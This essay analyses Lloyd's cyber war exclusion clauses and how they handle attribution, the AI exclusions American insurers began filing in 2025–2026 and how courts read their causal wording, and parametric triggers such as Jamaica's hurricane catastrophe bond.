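The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (LMA5564) is the broadest of the 2021 clauses because it excludes every state cyber operation, however small. Andrew Hill of the broker WTW said in 2023 that nobody was using it, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023). But it is also the simplest, so the changes are easiest to see by comparing it with its replacement, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (LMA5564A, 2023).

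| Element | LMA5564 (2021) | LMA5564A (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss excluded | "any loss" | "that part of any loss" |
| Causal phrase for war | "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through or in consequence of" | "directly or indirectly arising from" |
| Causal phrase for a cyber operation | Same as for war | "arising from" |
| Burden of proof | On the insurer | On the insurer, "unchanged by this clause" |
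| Who must be behind the operation | A state, or someone acting "on behalf of" one | A state, or someone under its direction or control |
| What the operation must aim to do | Disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information | The same, or copy or remove information, or impair a computer's functioning |
| Whose computers | Those "of or in another state" | Any |

The 2023 clause still excludes losses linked "directly or indirectly" to war, but it drops those words for cyber operations. Suppose a state's malware disables a payroll company, and a customer's staff accidentally delete their own files while working around the outage. The deletion is probably an indirect consequence of the malware, so the 2021 clause would exclude it. Under the 2023 clause, an English court would probably ask whether the malware was a proximate cause, and the policyholder could argue that the staff's mistake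 was a new proximate cause.

The words "that part of any loss" help a policyholder whose losses can be separated. If state malware shuts one office and an ordinary power failure shuts another, the insurer can refuse only the first loss. They help much less when two causes produce a single loss. Under the *Wayne Tank* rule, an English insurer can refuse all of an indivisible loss if the cyber operation was one of two proximate causes, even though neither clause has anti-concurrent causation wording.

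The new definition of a cyber operation covers fewer attackers but more kinds of acts. Patriotic hackers who attack a foreign company without orders might be acting on their government's behalf, but they are not under its direction or control. But the exclusion now covers a spy who copies a customer database without damaging anything, which was doubtful under the 2021 wording.

LMA5564A also omits the phrase "of or in another state", so it seems to apply when a government attacks computers in its own country. The Lloyd's Market Association's covering bulletin, *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023), explains that the three narrower clauses are not drafted to exclude a state's attack on another part of itself, except in or just before an armed conflict. That limit is hard to find in the clauses' definitions.

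### Three steps in 2021, one sentence in 2023

All the 2021 clauses used the same test of attribution. The "primary but not exclusive factor" was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located blamed another state. Until that government did so, the insurer could rely on an "objectively reasonable" inference, and the parties agreed that "during this period no loss shall be paid". If the government took an unreasonable time, made no attribution or declared itself unable to make one, the insurer had to prove attribution from other available evidence.

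The second step caused problems. The clause set no deadline, and it is hard to tell a government that has not yet attributed an attack from one that never will. An insurer could therefore withhold payment for as long as this stayed unclear. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, the policyholders' law firm Farella Braun + Martel objected that the step reduced the insurer's burden from proof to a reasonable inference, and that government attribution was "obviously subject to political pressures or whims". Marsh argued that a paragraph about attribution should not change the burden of proof.

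The drafters largely conceded the point in LMA5564A, under which the insurer and policyholder "will consider such objectively reasonable evidence that is available to them". That evidence may include a formal attribution by the government of the country where the computer is located. The clause no longer ranks a government statement above other evidence or bars payment while the parties wait. The programme for the International Bar Association's *IBA Insurance Conference 2023* (2023) described the earlier mechanism as "much-criticised" and the new clauses as focused instead on the severity of the attack.

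The 2023 sentence is fairer to policyholders, but it is barely a mechanism for deciding attribution. It requires the insurer and the policyholder, who have opposite interests, to look at the evidence, and provides no way to resolve their likely disagreement. A court or arbitrator would then decide, with the burden of proof on the insurer, much as they would without the sentence.

That may be why the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) was willing to publish a second version of each clause without attribution language. LMA5567B, the "B" form of its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), is otherwise the same as LMA5567A. A policy may deal with attribution elsewhere, or the parties may be content with the ordinary rules of proof. Lloyd's accepts a B version only if the insurer shows that it has agreed an attribution mechanism with its policyholders or gives a robust reason for not needing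 one. The omission is still common. In a list of wordings it has assessed, the LMA notes that clauses from Beazley and Mosaic, and several from AIG and Zurich, lack attribution language.

### When a country becomes an "impacted state"

Most insurers chose narrower clauses, which exclude a state-backed attack outside a war only if it does enough damage to a country. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (2023), or LMA5566A, excludes losses from war and from cyber operations that are part of a war or the immediate preparation for one. It also excludes losses from a cyber operation that creates an "impacted state", meaning a state that suffers a "major detrimental impact" to its security or defence, or to its functioning because an essential service has failed. Essential services include banks, health services and utilities, but others can also qualify.

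The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), or LMA5567A, is the most popular of the set. It has the same three exclusions and adds a carve-back, which restores cover for some of the excluded losses. If an operation cripples one country and the malware spreads, the policy still covers computers that are physically outside that country. A company's crippled servers inside the country would remain excluded even if its head office were abroad.

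The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) mistakenly printed this carve-back in LMA5565A and LMA5566A as well. Its *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updates* (2023) removed it on 30 January, but the corrected LMA5566A is still dated 18 January. Two versions of LMA5566A with the same date therefore treat a computer abroad in opposite ways.

The reinsurer Munich Re developed its own version with Marsh in 2022. Its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* uses the impacted-state threshold and the carve-back, and the LMA drew on it for the 2023 revision. It differs on attribution, because it relies on the finding of the impacted state's government, wherever the policyholder's computers are. It also keeps the insurer's "reasonable inference" as a second step, but without the ban on payment. If an attack is part of a war but has no major impact on any country, there is no impacted state and so no government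 to make the finding.

### NotPetya under each clause

Suppose Merck had bought a cyber policy with one of these clauses, and its insurer could prove that Russia directed NotPetya. Coverage for Merck's American computers would then depend on whether the attack was part of a war and, if not, whether it made Ukraine an impacted state. The last row of the table is Marsh's own clause, not the one it wrote with Munich Re.

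| Clause | Part of a war | Not part of a war, but Ukraine was an impacted state | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMA5564, LMA5564A, LMA5564B | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| LMA5566A | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| LMA5567A, Munich Re | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Marsh | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The 2021 wording of LMA5564 and its two 2023 replacements lead to the same result, but at different times. Under the 2021 wording, the insurer could have refused all payment until the United States blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the NotPetya attack. Merck's network was global, so the parties would also have had to argue about what counted as an unreasonable wait for machines in a country whose government blamed nobody.

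A buyer of LMA5567A might overlook the first column. The carve-back applies only to the impacted-state exclusion, not to the war exclusion, so an attack that is part of a war is excluded everywhere. The clause defines war to include armed conflict in a rebellion, so an insurer would not have to prove that Russian troops were fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2017, but it would have to prove that NotPetya, malware hidden in accounting software, was part of the conflict there. The New Jersey judges thought NotPetya too weakly linked to any military action, and Merck would have made the same argument under this clause.

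Not all brokers read the clauses this way. Lockton's *Cyber insurance* describes a company based in a neutral country with offices in a country at war. State malware hits those offices and spreads through the company worldwide. Lockton thinks the losses elsewhere may not be excluded, because they have no direct connection to the war. That is a sensible commercial result, but it is hard to reconcile with LMA5567A, since those losses still arise from an operation that was part of a war. Lloyd's own classification also counts against Lockton's reading. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024, Market Bulletin Y5433) puts clauses that cover war-related attacks outside the warring states in a separate category, Type 4, which includes the Marsh clause but not LMA5567A. Lloyd's has not allowed its syndicates to use Type 4 clauses since 1 January 2025, so they can no longer offer the only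 wording in the table under which Merck is always covered.

### Objections, and the attacks of 2026

Hill questioned the decision to leave "major detrimental impact" undefined. A global insurer had told him that the LMA had only moved the argument from the meaning of "war" to the meaning of a new phrase. Patrick Davison of the LMA replied that a definition would probably have turned into a list of things that might happen, which the drafters did not want. Helga Munger of Munich Re said the drafters had used British guidelines on critical national infrastructure as a reference, and she thought these showed how high the threshold is. But the clauses do not mention the guidelines, so a policyholder would have no particular reason to know of them. Simmons & Simmons ask how long an impairment must last, and whether the exclusion still applies if a state restores its security quickly.

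An insurer could have trouble meeting this threshold even when an attack hits a utility. In the summer of 2026, cyberattacks hit water systems in at least seven American states, including more than 30 systems in Minnesota. Snape (2026), in *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*, reported that several utilities switched to manual operation and the water stayed safe. Water supply is an essential service, but the United States kept functioning, and Minnesota is not a sovereign state. Federal investigators suspected Iran but had not definitively blamed anyone.

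Governments can also attribute cyberattacks quickly. On 11 March 2026, during the war that began when American and Israeli forces struck Iran in February, an attacker wiped computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. A group called Handala claimed responsibility. Eight days later the US Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized Handala's web domains and said Iran's intelligence ministry had used one of them to claim credit for the attack. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that the department described Handala as a persona of a hacking unit within the ministry.

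Yet *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026) reported on 23 March that the US government had made no formal determination. An insurer would reasonably treat the announcement as one. A policyholder could reply that claiming credit for an attack is not the same as carrying it out. The clauses do not define "formal or official attribution", so it is unclear whether a statement made to justify seizing a website counts.

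Araullo discusses the attack as a test of the major-impact threshold, which damage to one company would be unlikely to meet. The greater danger to a policyholder in Stryker's position is the war exclusion, which has no threshold. The United States was fighting Iran, and Stryker had a $450 million contract with the Department of Defense. Going by Lockton's examples, an attack on a weapons maker in a country at war is probably part of the war, while an attack on a drinks maker probably is not. A medical device maker with a military contract falls somewhere between those two cases.

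Insurers do not necessarily gain from this uncertainty, since they have to prove that the exclusion applies. In Wilson Elser's *Law360 Quotes Meer on Cyber War Exclusion Uncertainty and Coverage Challenges* (2026), Jonathan Meer, a lawyer who speaks from the insurer's side, says that insurers also find it difficult to tie an attack to a state. Lockton knows of no cyber claim that an insurer has denied under a war exclusion, but it warns that gathering evidence can delay even the claims that insurers end up paying. Simmons & Simmons suggest that insurers could pay the immediate costs of responding to a breach while reserving the right to refuse the rest, which seems a better interim rule than the 2021 one.

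The number of wordings is a separate problem. Large companies buy cover in a tower, a stack of policies in which each insurer pays once the loss exceeds the limit of the policy below. Hill had seen clients offered five to seven different war exclusions in one tower. One policy could therefore exclude an attack that another policy in the same tower covers. By 2026 Lloyd's had approved 48 cyber exclusion wordings, according to Insurance Business' *The Iran War's hidden insurance crisis*.

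Some insurers have begun to sell cover for the excluded attacks separately. In April, Canopius (2026) launched a policy for state-sponsored attacks that are part of a physical conflict or that significantly affect a country's operations. It sells this alongside a cyber policy on which it is the lead insurer. A similar product for American utilities followed in July. Recamara (2026), in *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*, reports that the product is meant to reduce the risk that an attribution dispute decides whether a claim is paid. An insurer that has written both policies has less to gain from arguing that a loss belongs under one rather than the other, though it may still prefer the policy with the lower limit.

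### Who would name the model?

An AI clause must settle a similar question, which is which AI system took the action that led to the loss. The LMA's drafters could build on an existing practice, because governments already investigate foreign hackers and sometimes name them. Governments have no such practice for software that goes wrong by itself. The analytics firm CyberCube has drawn up six families of AI loss event for insurers, which *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) introduces with the words "No Attacker. No Breach. Still A Loss." An AI clause therefore can't rely on a government to identify, for example, the model that threw away a distributor's food.

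The developer of the model is the most obvious substitute, because it may hold records of what the model received and produced, but the developer and its liability insurer both have a strong stake in the answer. A public body, such as an accident investigator or a government AI institute, would be more independent, but would probably investigate only large incidents, and on its own timetable. Such a body might suit a backstop, where one finding has to apply to thousands of claims. For an ordinary policy, an independent expert whom both sides agree on when they sign the contract is more realistic, provided the policy also gives the expert access to the logs.

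The parties would still need a fallback for cases where the expert cannot reach a finding. The 2021 clauses show the danger of suspending payment until someone else attributes the attack, so the policy should set a date after which the ordinary burden of proof applies. Under an exclusion, the insurer would then pay if nobody could identify the system. In a specialist AI policy, the same fallback would leave the loss with the policyholder, who has to prove that it is covered. Copying an attribution paragraph from one kind of policy into the other therefore changes who bears the risk of missing evidence.

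Inference is also becoming less reliable as a fallback. Investigators judge whether a state was behind an attack partly by how skilled the attack was. Jake Bernardes, security chief of Gambit Security, argues in *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State* (Hinton, 2026) that AI agents now let one unskilled person look like a nation state. If so, an insurer that infers state involvement from the quality of the malware will be wrong more often.

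Even a prompt and impartial finding would only identify the system. In the warehouse case, nobody doubts which model drafted the disposal order. The distributor and its insurer disagree about whether the model or the date tool caused the loss, which an attribution clause does not resolve.

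## The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, business insurance policies rarely mentioned AI. If a manufacturer's product injured someone, its liability insurer generally paid regardless of whether a human inspector or a computer program had missed the defect. These policies cover what insurers call silent AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background. A silent policy rarely requires anyone to decide which, but an AI exclusion can make the whole claim depend on it.

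Insurers went through something similar with cyber risk. Standard policies turned out to cover hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced. Merck's property policies, for example, covered its losses from NotPetya. Lyons (2026) describes in *Arising Out of AI?* how insurers then introduced cyber exclusions and separate cyber policies, and thinks the same is happening with AI, but faster.

### Why insurers moved against silent AI

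Insurers set premiums using records of past losses, but they have few such records for AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, partly because insurers often could not tell whether their customers used AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report by the think tank CSIS, cites the survey and illustrates how widely losses vary, from 812 Canadian dollars for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. The comparison somewhat overstates the variation, because the settlement concerned copyright works used to train a model, not a model's mistake. But claims are increasing, and the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like)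 grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025.

The other worry is correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once. Fires in different factories are mostly independent, so insurers can use everyone's premiums to pay the few who have a fire, but thousands of companies may rely on the same AI model. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, which he called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Lyons describes a smaller version, in which a miscalibrated vision system on a production line passes an entire defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims.

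This is a good reason to exclude or cap losses from the failure of a widely shared model, but a weaker reason to exclude every loss that involved AI, such as a builder's single wrong estimate. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard American exclusions, defended them more generally, telling Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters might refuse to insure a risk at all.

### Which part of the clause does the excluding

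An AI exclusion can apply to software that companies have used for decades if it defines AI broadly, and to losses to which the software contributed little if its causal phrase is broad. The three best-known wordings differ in both their definition of AI and their causal phrase.

| Wording | What counts as AI | Causal phrase | Main source of breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO forms | Systems trained on data that can create content or responses | "arising out of" | The causal phrase, in states that read it broadly |
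| W.R. Berkley | Almost any system that infers outputs from inputs | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | The definition |
| Hamilton | Systems that generate content from user prompts | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | The causal phrase |

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American insurers base their commercial general liability (CGL) policies. These policies cover claims by other people for injury, damage and certain other wrongs such as defamation. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes three optional AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal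 and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to a separate form that covers injury or damage from products sold and work completed. None of them would affect the food distributor's claim for its own destroyed stock, which falls under a property policy, but CG 40 47 could matter if the distributor's AI agent shipped spoiled food and customers fell ill.

All three forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system or model that, after training on data, has the "ability to create content or responses". A language model that a company uses only to sort invoices still counts, because it has the ability to write. "Responses" is vaguer and could arguably include a bare yes or no.

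The ISO causal phrase is shorter than the others but still broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. A later claim could fall within the exclusion, because the wording sets no minimum for how much of the work must involve AI. But the estimate would have to contribute to the injury, so the exclusion should not apply if the contractor used AI to price the roof and a visitor trips over a paving stone.

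Berkley wrote its "absolute" exclusion for policies covering company managers, pension trustees and professional mistakes. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints it in full. The causal phrase is conventional, and the exclusion is broad mainly because of the words that follow it. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", and it defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Gale, in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, found that this closely follows a definition agreed by the OECD, a group of 38 countries, and suggests that a statistical model might qualify. The OECD wrote its definition for legislation, which can define AI broadly and then regulate only some uses of it, whereas Berkley's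 exclusion applies to any use.

Berkley also lists examples, including a failure to detect content that a third party made with AI, so a company that uses no AI could lose cover. If a fraudster uses AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and the finance director sends the fraudster company money, shareholders may sue the director for being fooled, and the insurer could refuse the claim.

Hamilton's definition is much narrower. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a blog post by lawyers for policyholders, it covers systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to user prompts, and it names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E. Google had already renamed Bard, but the list is only illustrative, so the old name does not affect the definition's scope. The exclusion's breadth comes from its causal phrase, "in any way involving". Dubose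 and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote a clause that uses the same phrase but is limited to AI used "by the insured", so a supplier's or fraudster's use of AI would not trigger it.

### Definitions that do not define

Some insurers filed definitions that would be difficult to apply. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", which is circular. Taken literally, the definition also makes a delivery van AI if its lane-keeping system is AI, so a claim over the van's leaking fuel tank would arise out of "artificial intelligence". A court would more likely treat the term as undefined and use its ordinary meaning, which changes over time.

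Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content that an AI tool produces, in a filing it later withdrew. That definition covers a false article but not the model that wrote it. The exclusion might therefore apply when the article defames someone, but not when an agent deletes a customer's files, because the agent has arguably produced no content. As Gale notes, the definition also left it unclear whether content from a non-generative tool counted.

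Cincinnati Financial made a subtler mistake by combining two definitions. Its wording opens with "any technology that allows machines to mimic human thinking or learning" and continues with the OECD's language, but ends with a phrase that seems to limit the whole definition to systems that generate synthetic content. An insurer would rely on the opening to refuse a claim over a biased hiring algorithm, and its customer would respond that the ending limits the exclusion to synthetic content. Berkley avoided this problem by using the words "without limitation" to introduce synthetic content as an example.

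### How American courts read the link

*Norman International, Inc. v. Admiral Insurance Company* (2022), the blind-cutting case that the *Merck* judges cited, concerned an exclusion that listed five kinds of link between an injury and the policyholder's operations in the excluded counties, from "caused by" to "in any way connected with". A lower appeal court had found no causal relationship between the injured employee's claims and the work that the policyholder, Richfield, did in the Home Depot store. The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that any one of the five links was enough, that "in any way connected with" did not require causation, and that supplying the blind-cutting machine was a sufficient connection.

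The judges explained that the employee would not have been using the machine if Richfield had not supplied it. Supplying the machine was therefore a but-for cause of the injury, so the case did not really test whether a merely incidental connection would be enough.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Mist Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Berkley Insurance Company* (2026) concerned the words "in any way involving", which Hamilton also uses for AI. Investors had accused Joseph Krivulka, who ran more than a dozen companies, of diverting business from one company to others he controlled. Berkley insured the managers of only one of his companies, and excluded claims in any way involving their wrongful acts in roles elsewhere. Five justices held that the exclusion removed all cover, even where Krivulka had allegedly acted for the insured company too. The majority said the wording did not require even but-for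 causation, the test the court below had used. Two dissenters thought the clause excluded only what he did in his uninsured roles, or was at least open to that reading. If an employee and an AI tool both contribute to a professional error, the policyholder will want a court to take the dissenters' approach.

New Jersey requires causation for "arising out of", but not proximate cause. The phrase can mean "originating from", "growing out of" or having a "substantial nexus" with the excluded thing. In *Flomerfelt v. Cardiello* (2010), a party guest blamed her injuries on an overdose of alcohol and drugs, and the hosts' policy excluded injury arising out of drug use. Nobody had yet established whether drugs, alcohol or something else was responsible, so the insurer had to defend the hosts. An insurer relying on the ISO wording would probably also have to defend its policyholder when either an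 AI fault or an ordinary fault might explain an injury.

Courts in other states read "arising out of" differently. IRMI's *Arising Out Of*, an insurance reference article, reports that most courts require only a broad causal connection, while some require something close to proximate cause. Nesbitt (2016), in *Court split 'arising out of' insurance policy exclusions*, found that Californian courts disagreed about the phrase in exclusions but agreed on reading it broadly in grants of cover. Hunton's *Cosby's Coverage Dispute Has Ramifications for Many Policyholders* discusses an even wider range of decisions. One required the excluded conduct to cause the harm directly, while in another, a federal court applying Washington law thought it unnecessary to analyse causation.

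Pennsylvania uses the but-for test. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it to an exclusion for losses "arising out of asbestos". The trial judge had thought the clause might mean only raw asbestos, but the appeals court held that it also applied to products containing asbestos. This may be the closest precedent for the ISO forms, which also name a thing rather than its use. By the same reasoning, the forms would apply to injuries from a product that failed because of a generative model inside it.

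An AI exclusion may still apply when a policyholder blames its own staff for the loss. *August 2025 Insurance Update* (Tugander and Mann, 2025) reports a Texas case in which an assault and battery exclusion barred cover for a negligence claim over a shooting at a rave. A company sued for careless supervision of an AI tool could lose its cover in the same way, because the claim still arises out of what the tool did.

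### A vision system that passes a bad batch

Suppose a worn press in Lyons's factory makes 8,000 cracked bicycle brake levers. A technician has calibrated the inspection camera wrongly, so the software passes them all. Some of the levers snap, and injured riders sue the manufacturer.

The manufacturer's best argument under the ISO forms is that a conventional vision system falls outside the definition, because it sorts images into good and bad and does not write or draw anything. The insurer could say that "pass" is a response, but a court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably disagree, given that the forms' examples are text, images, audio, video and code. The answer changes if the software uses a general-purpose model that can also describe images in words, because that model has the "ability to create content" even if the factory never uses it. Two factories with the same press,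 the same badly set camera and the same injuries could therefore have different cover because their software suppliers chose different models.

If the definition applies, the insurer still has to prove the link between the AI system and the loss. A properly calibrated inspection would have stopped the cracked levers from leaving the factory, which satisfies the but-for test and probably New Jersey's "substantial nexus" test. In a state that requires something closer to proximate cause, the manufacturer could argue that the worn press was the real cause. If the cracks had been too fine for any inspection to detect, the AI system would have made no difference, and a but-for exclusion would not apply. An insurer whose exclusion uses the words "in any way involving" could still refuse the claim, because an AI system had inspected every lever.

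Hamilton's definition would probably not include this system, because nobody prompts it. Berkley's definition clearly would, so its exclusion could apply if shareholders sued the manufacturer's directors over the recall.

### When a complaint alleges AI

American liability insurers usually have a duty to defend their customers in court as well as to pay damages. Courts normally decide whether that duty exists by comparing the plaintiff's complaint with the policy. If any claim in the complaint is potentially covered, the insurer generally has to defend the whole case.

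The word "alleged" in Berkley's exclusion weakens this protection. An insurer could refuse to defend a company that never used AI because a plaintiff wrongly said it did. CSIS warns that a plaintiff need only assert AI involvement, "however weakly". That slightly overstates the effect of Berkley's wording, which still requires the claim to be based upon, arise out of or be attributable to the alleged use. A passing mention of a chatbot in a complaint should not be enough to trigger the exclusion, though it might be under a clause that combines "alleged" with "in any way involving", at least in New Jersey.

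Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls the result "classification risk", because cover may depend on how the plaintiff's lawyer describes the facts. Plaintiffs usually want a defendant to have insurance, so a careful lawyer will avoid mentioning AI.

The complaint's silence may not help the policyholder, however. New Jersey judges may look beyond the complaint when cover depends on a fact that the trial will not settle. In *Norman*, the injured employee's trial would have decided whether the machine was defective, not whether her injury was connected with Richfield's operations in an excluded county. The judges' standard illustration is a policy that covers the owner's Ford but not his Chevrolet. The insurer need not defend a claim over a crash involving the Chevrolet just because the plaintiff wrote "Ford". In the brake-lever case, a jury could find the levers defective without deciding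 whether the inspection software was generative. Jesse and Fiur (2022), in *NJ High Court Ruling Doesn't Negate Insurer Duty To Defend*, call this a narrow exception, but AI exclusions are likely to bring many cases within it.

### Meta's insurers and the meaning of "accident"

Insurers can sometimes refuse a technology claim without any AI exclusion. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Superior Court ruled in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* that Meta's liability insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over harm to users of its social media platforms. Applying California law, the court held that Meta's intentional design and operation of the platforms was not an "accident" under the policies (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend*, 2026). In Judge Sheldon Rennie's view, the plaintiffs did not allege that harm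 from platforms "deliberately designed to maximize engagement" was "mere fortuity" (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2026). The decision also covered claims that the plaintiffs had framed as negligence (Salimbene and Fliegel, *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling*, 2026). If the decision is upheld, more than 20 insurers could benefit.

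The judge ruled on whether Meta's alleged conduct was accidental, but did not decide whether the recommendation algorithms caused the users' injuries or how much they contributed compared with other influences on a child. A California jury separately held Meta and YouTube liable in March.

William Um, a policyholder lawyer quoted by Perkins Coie, objected that companies often act deliberately without intending harm. The objection has force, because companies design almost all their products deliberately. But the ruling has limited relevance to AI errors. The brake-lever manufacturer's case differs from Meta's because nobody intended the camera to pass cracked parts, though a company that tunes a chatbot to keep people talking may be in much the same position as Meta.

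### Objections from brokers and policyholders

Nick Studer of Marsh thinks that much AI risk is an existing risk in a new form, and that it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" leading to a loss. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, also quotes Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, on the "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers cite the same lack of claims as a reason to exclude AI, because without more claims they cannot price the risk. Studer's point is stronger, and it is mainly an objection to broad causal phrases. Wording such as "in any way involving" lets an insurer exclude a loss without separating AI from the other causes, so the insurer benefits from the problem Studer describes.

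Policyholder Pulse argues that courts should not let an exclusion "swallow" the cover a customer has bought. If a company uses AI in marketing, logistics, hiring and customer service, an exclusion for every claim connected with AI could remove most of its cover. The argument is convincing for a software company whose only product is an AI system, but less so for a manufacturer, whose machines can still injure people in ways that have nothing to do with AI. It will become more convincing for manufacturers as AI spreads through factories.

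Rosanes objects that he found no admitted insurer, meaning one that files its policies with state regulators, offering replacement cover for generative AI. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber cover when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies.

### How AI policies define a covered event

Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, but most define the insured event by a type of failure rather than by the technology alone. Testudo, which works with Lloyd's, designed a liability policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI. It covers financial loss from errors "arising from AI outputs". For bodily injury and property damage, it requires "reliance on, or interaction with" those outputs. It also covers defamation and infringement caused by AI outputs, and the disclosure of confidential data in them.

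That wording does not fully fill the gap left by the ISO exclusion. If a generative model steers a warehouse robot into a visitor, the injury arises out of generative AI, so CG 40 47 excludes it. But the visitor did not rely on an AI output, and being hit by a robot may not count as "interaction". Testudo also said that it would not initially insure companies that customise a model to build their own application, which is how many businesses build agents.

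Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers specialise in different failures. Munich Re emphasises models that perform worse than promised, Armilla emphasises hallucinations (false statements by a model) and general AI liability, and Coalition emphasises deepfakes. The study used insurers' public statements, not signed contracts, so its count of covered threats is an upper bound. Insurers and policyholders could also dispute what broader labels such as "AI model error" cover. In the warehouse case, the model accurately processed wrong dates from a tool, and an insurer could deny that the model made an error.

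These policies also have low limits. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, but CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

### How far the exclusions have spread

The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found no generative AI exclusions in state filings in mid-2025. By 31 July 2026 it had counted 4,078 records across 49 states and the District of Columbia, 2,369 of them in force. New filings peaked at 413 in February 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April.

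These figures measure permission to use an exclusion, not how many customers have policies that contain one. A single insurer can generate dozens of records by filing the same form in many states. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April, but AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

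Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that insurers' filings increasingly define generative AI to include autonomous agents as well as language models and image generators. A presenter it quotes warned of "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". The broader definition may make little difference for an agent built on a language model, like the food distributor's, because the model already fits the ISO definition. It matters more for agents that generate no content, such as a program that reorders stock by a learned rule.

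Courts have not yet given clear guidance on any of these clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there had been no bellwether case on AI exclusions. She expects the first disputes to concern policies covering company managers and professional errors. *Mist* involved a managers' policy, so it will be the obvious precedent in New Jersey for the words "in any way involving". It won't help courts decide what counts as generative AI.

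## Parametric triggers: from storms and cloud outages to AI catastrophe bonds

A parametric contract pays according to a measurement, so it avoids the disputes about cause that arise under AI exclusions, and the customer does not have to prove how much it lost. The contract specifies an index, such as the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane, and a threshold the index must pass. It also names a data source and a calculation agent, who compares the data with the threshold, and includes a schedule that sets the size of the payment.

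Most parametric contracts cover natural disasters. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have extended them to cloud computing. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports that insurers are testing parametric triggers as they adapt their policies to generative AI.

### Nineteen boxes around Jamaica

In 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond that gave Jamaica $150 million of hurricane cover. Payment depended on a storm's central pressure, which falls as a hurricane gets stronger. *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, from the trade news site Artemis, describes a grid of 19 boxes on and around the island, each with its own pressure threshold. Jamaica would be paid if a storm's centre crossed a box while its pressure was at or below that box's threshold. Payouts ranged from 30% of the bond, or $45 million, to 100% for the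 most intense storms. The National Hurricane Center, a US government agency, supplied the data, and the risk modelling firm AIR Worldwide was the calculation agent.

The agent had very little discretion. The World Bank's *Prospectus Supplement* (2021) for Jamaica's previous bond made AIR's findings "final and binding" unless someone gave written notice of a manifest error within three business days. AIR did not have to check the reported pressure, and nobody could object that another method would have produced a fairer result. Merck and its insurers, by contrast, spent years in court over the meaning of the word "hostile".

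A parametric contract also has to specify which version of the data counts. Older bonds used a storm record that meteorologists sometimes revised for weeks, which left investors waiting. Artemis reports that the 2024 bond used a preliminary record, available soon after a storm. The parties got a quick result and accepted that a later correction might not change it. First reports of AI incidents are often wrong too, so an AI trigger would also have to specify whether to use early reports or wait for corrected ones.

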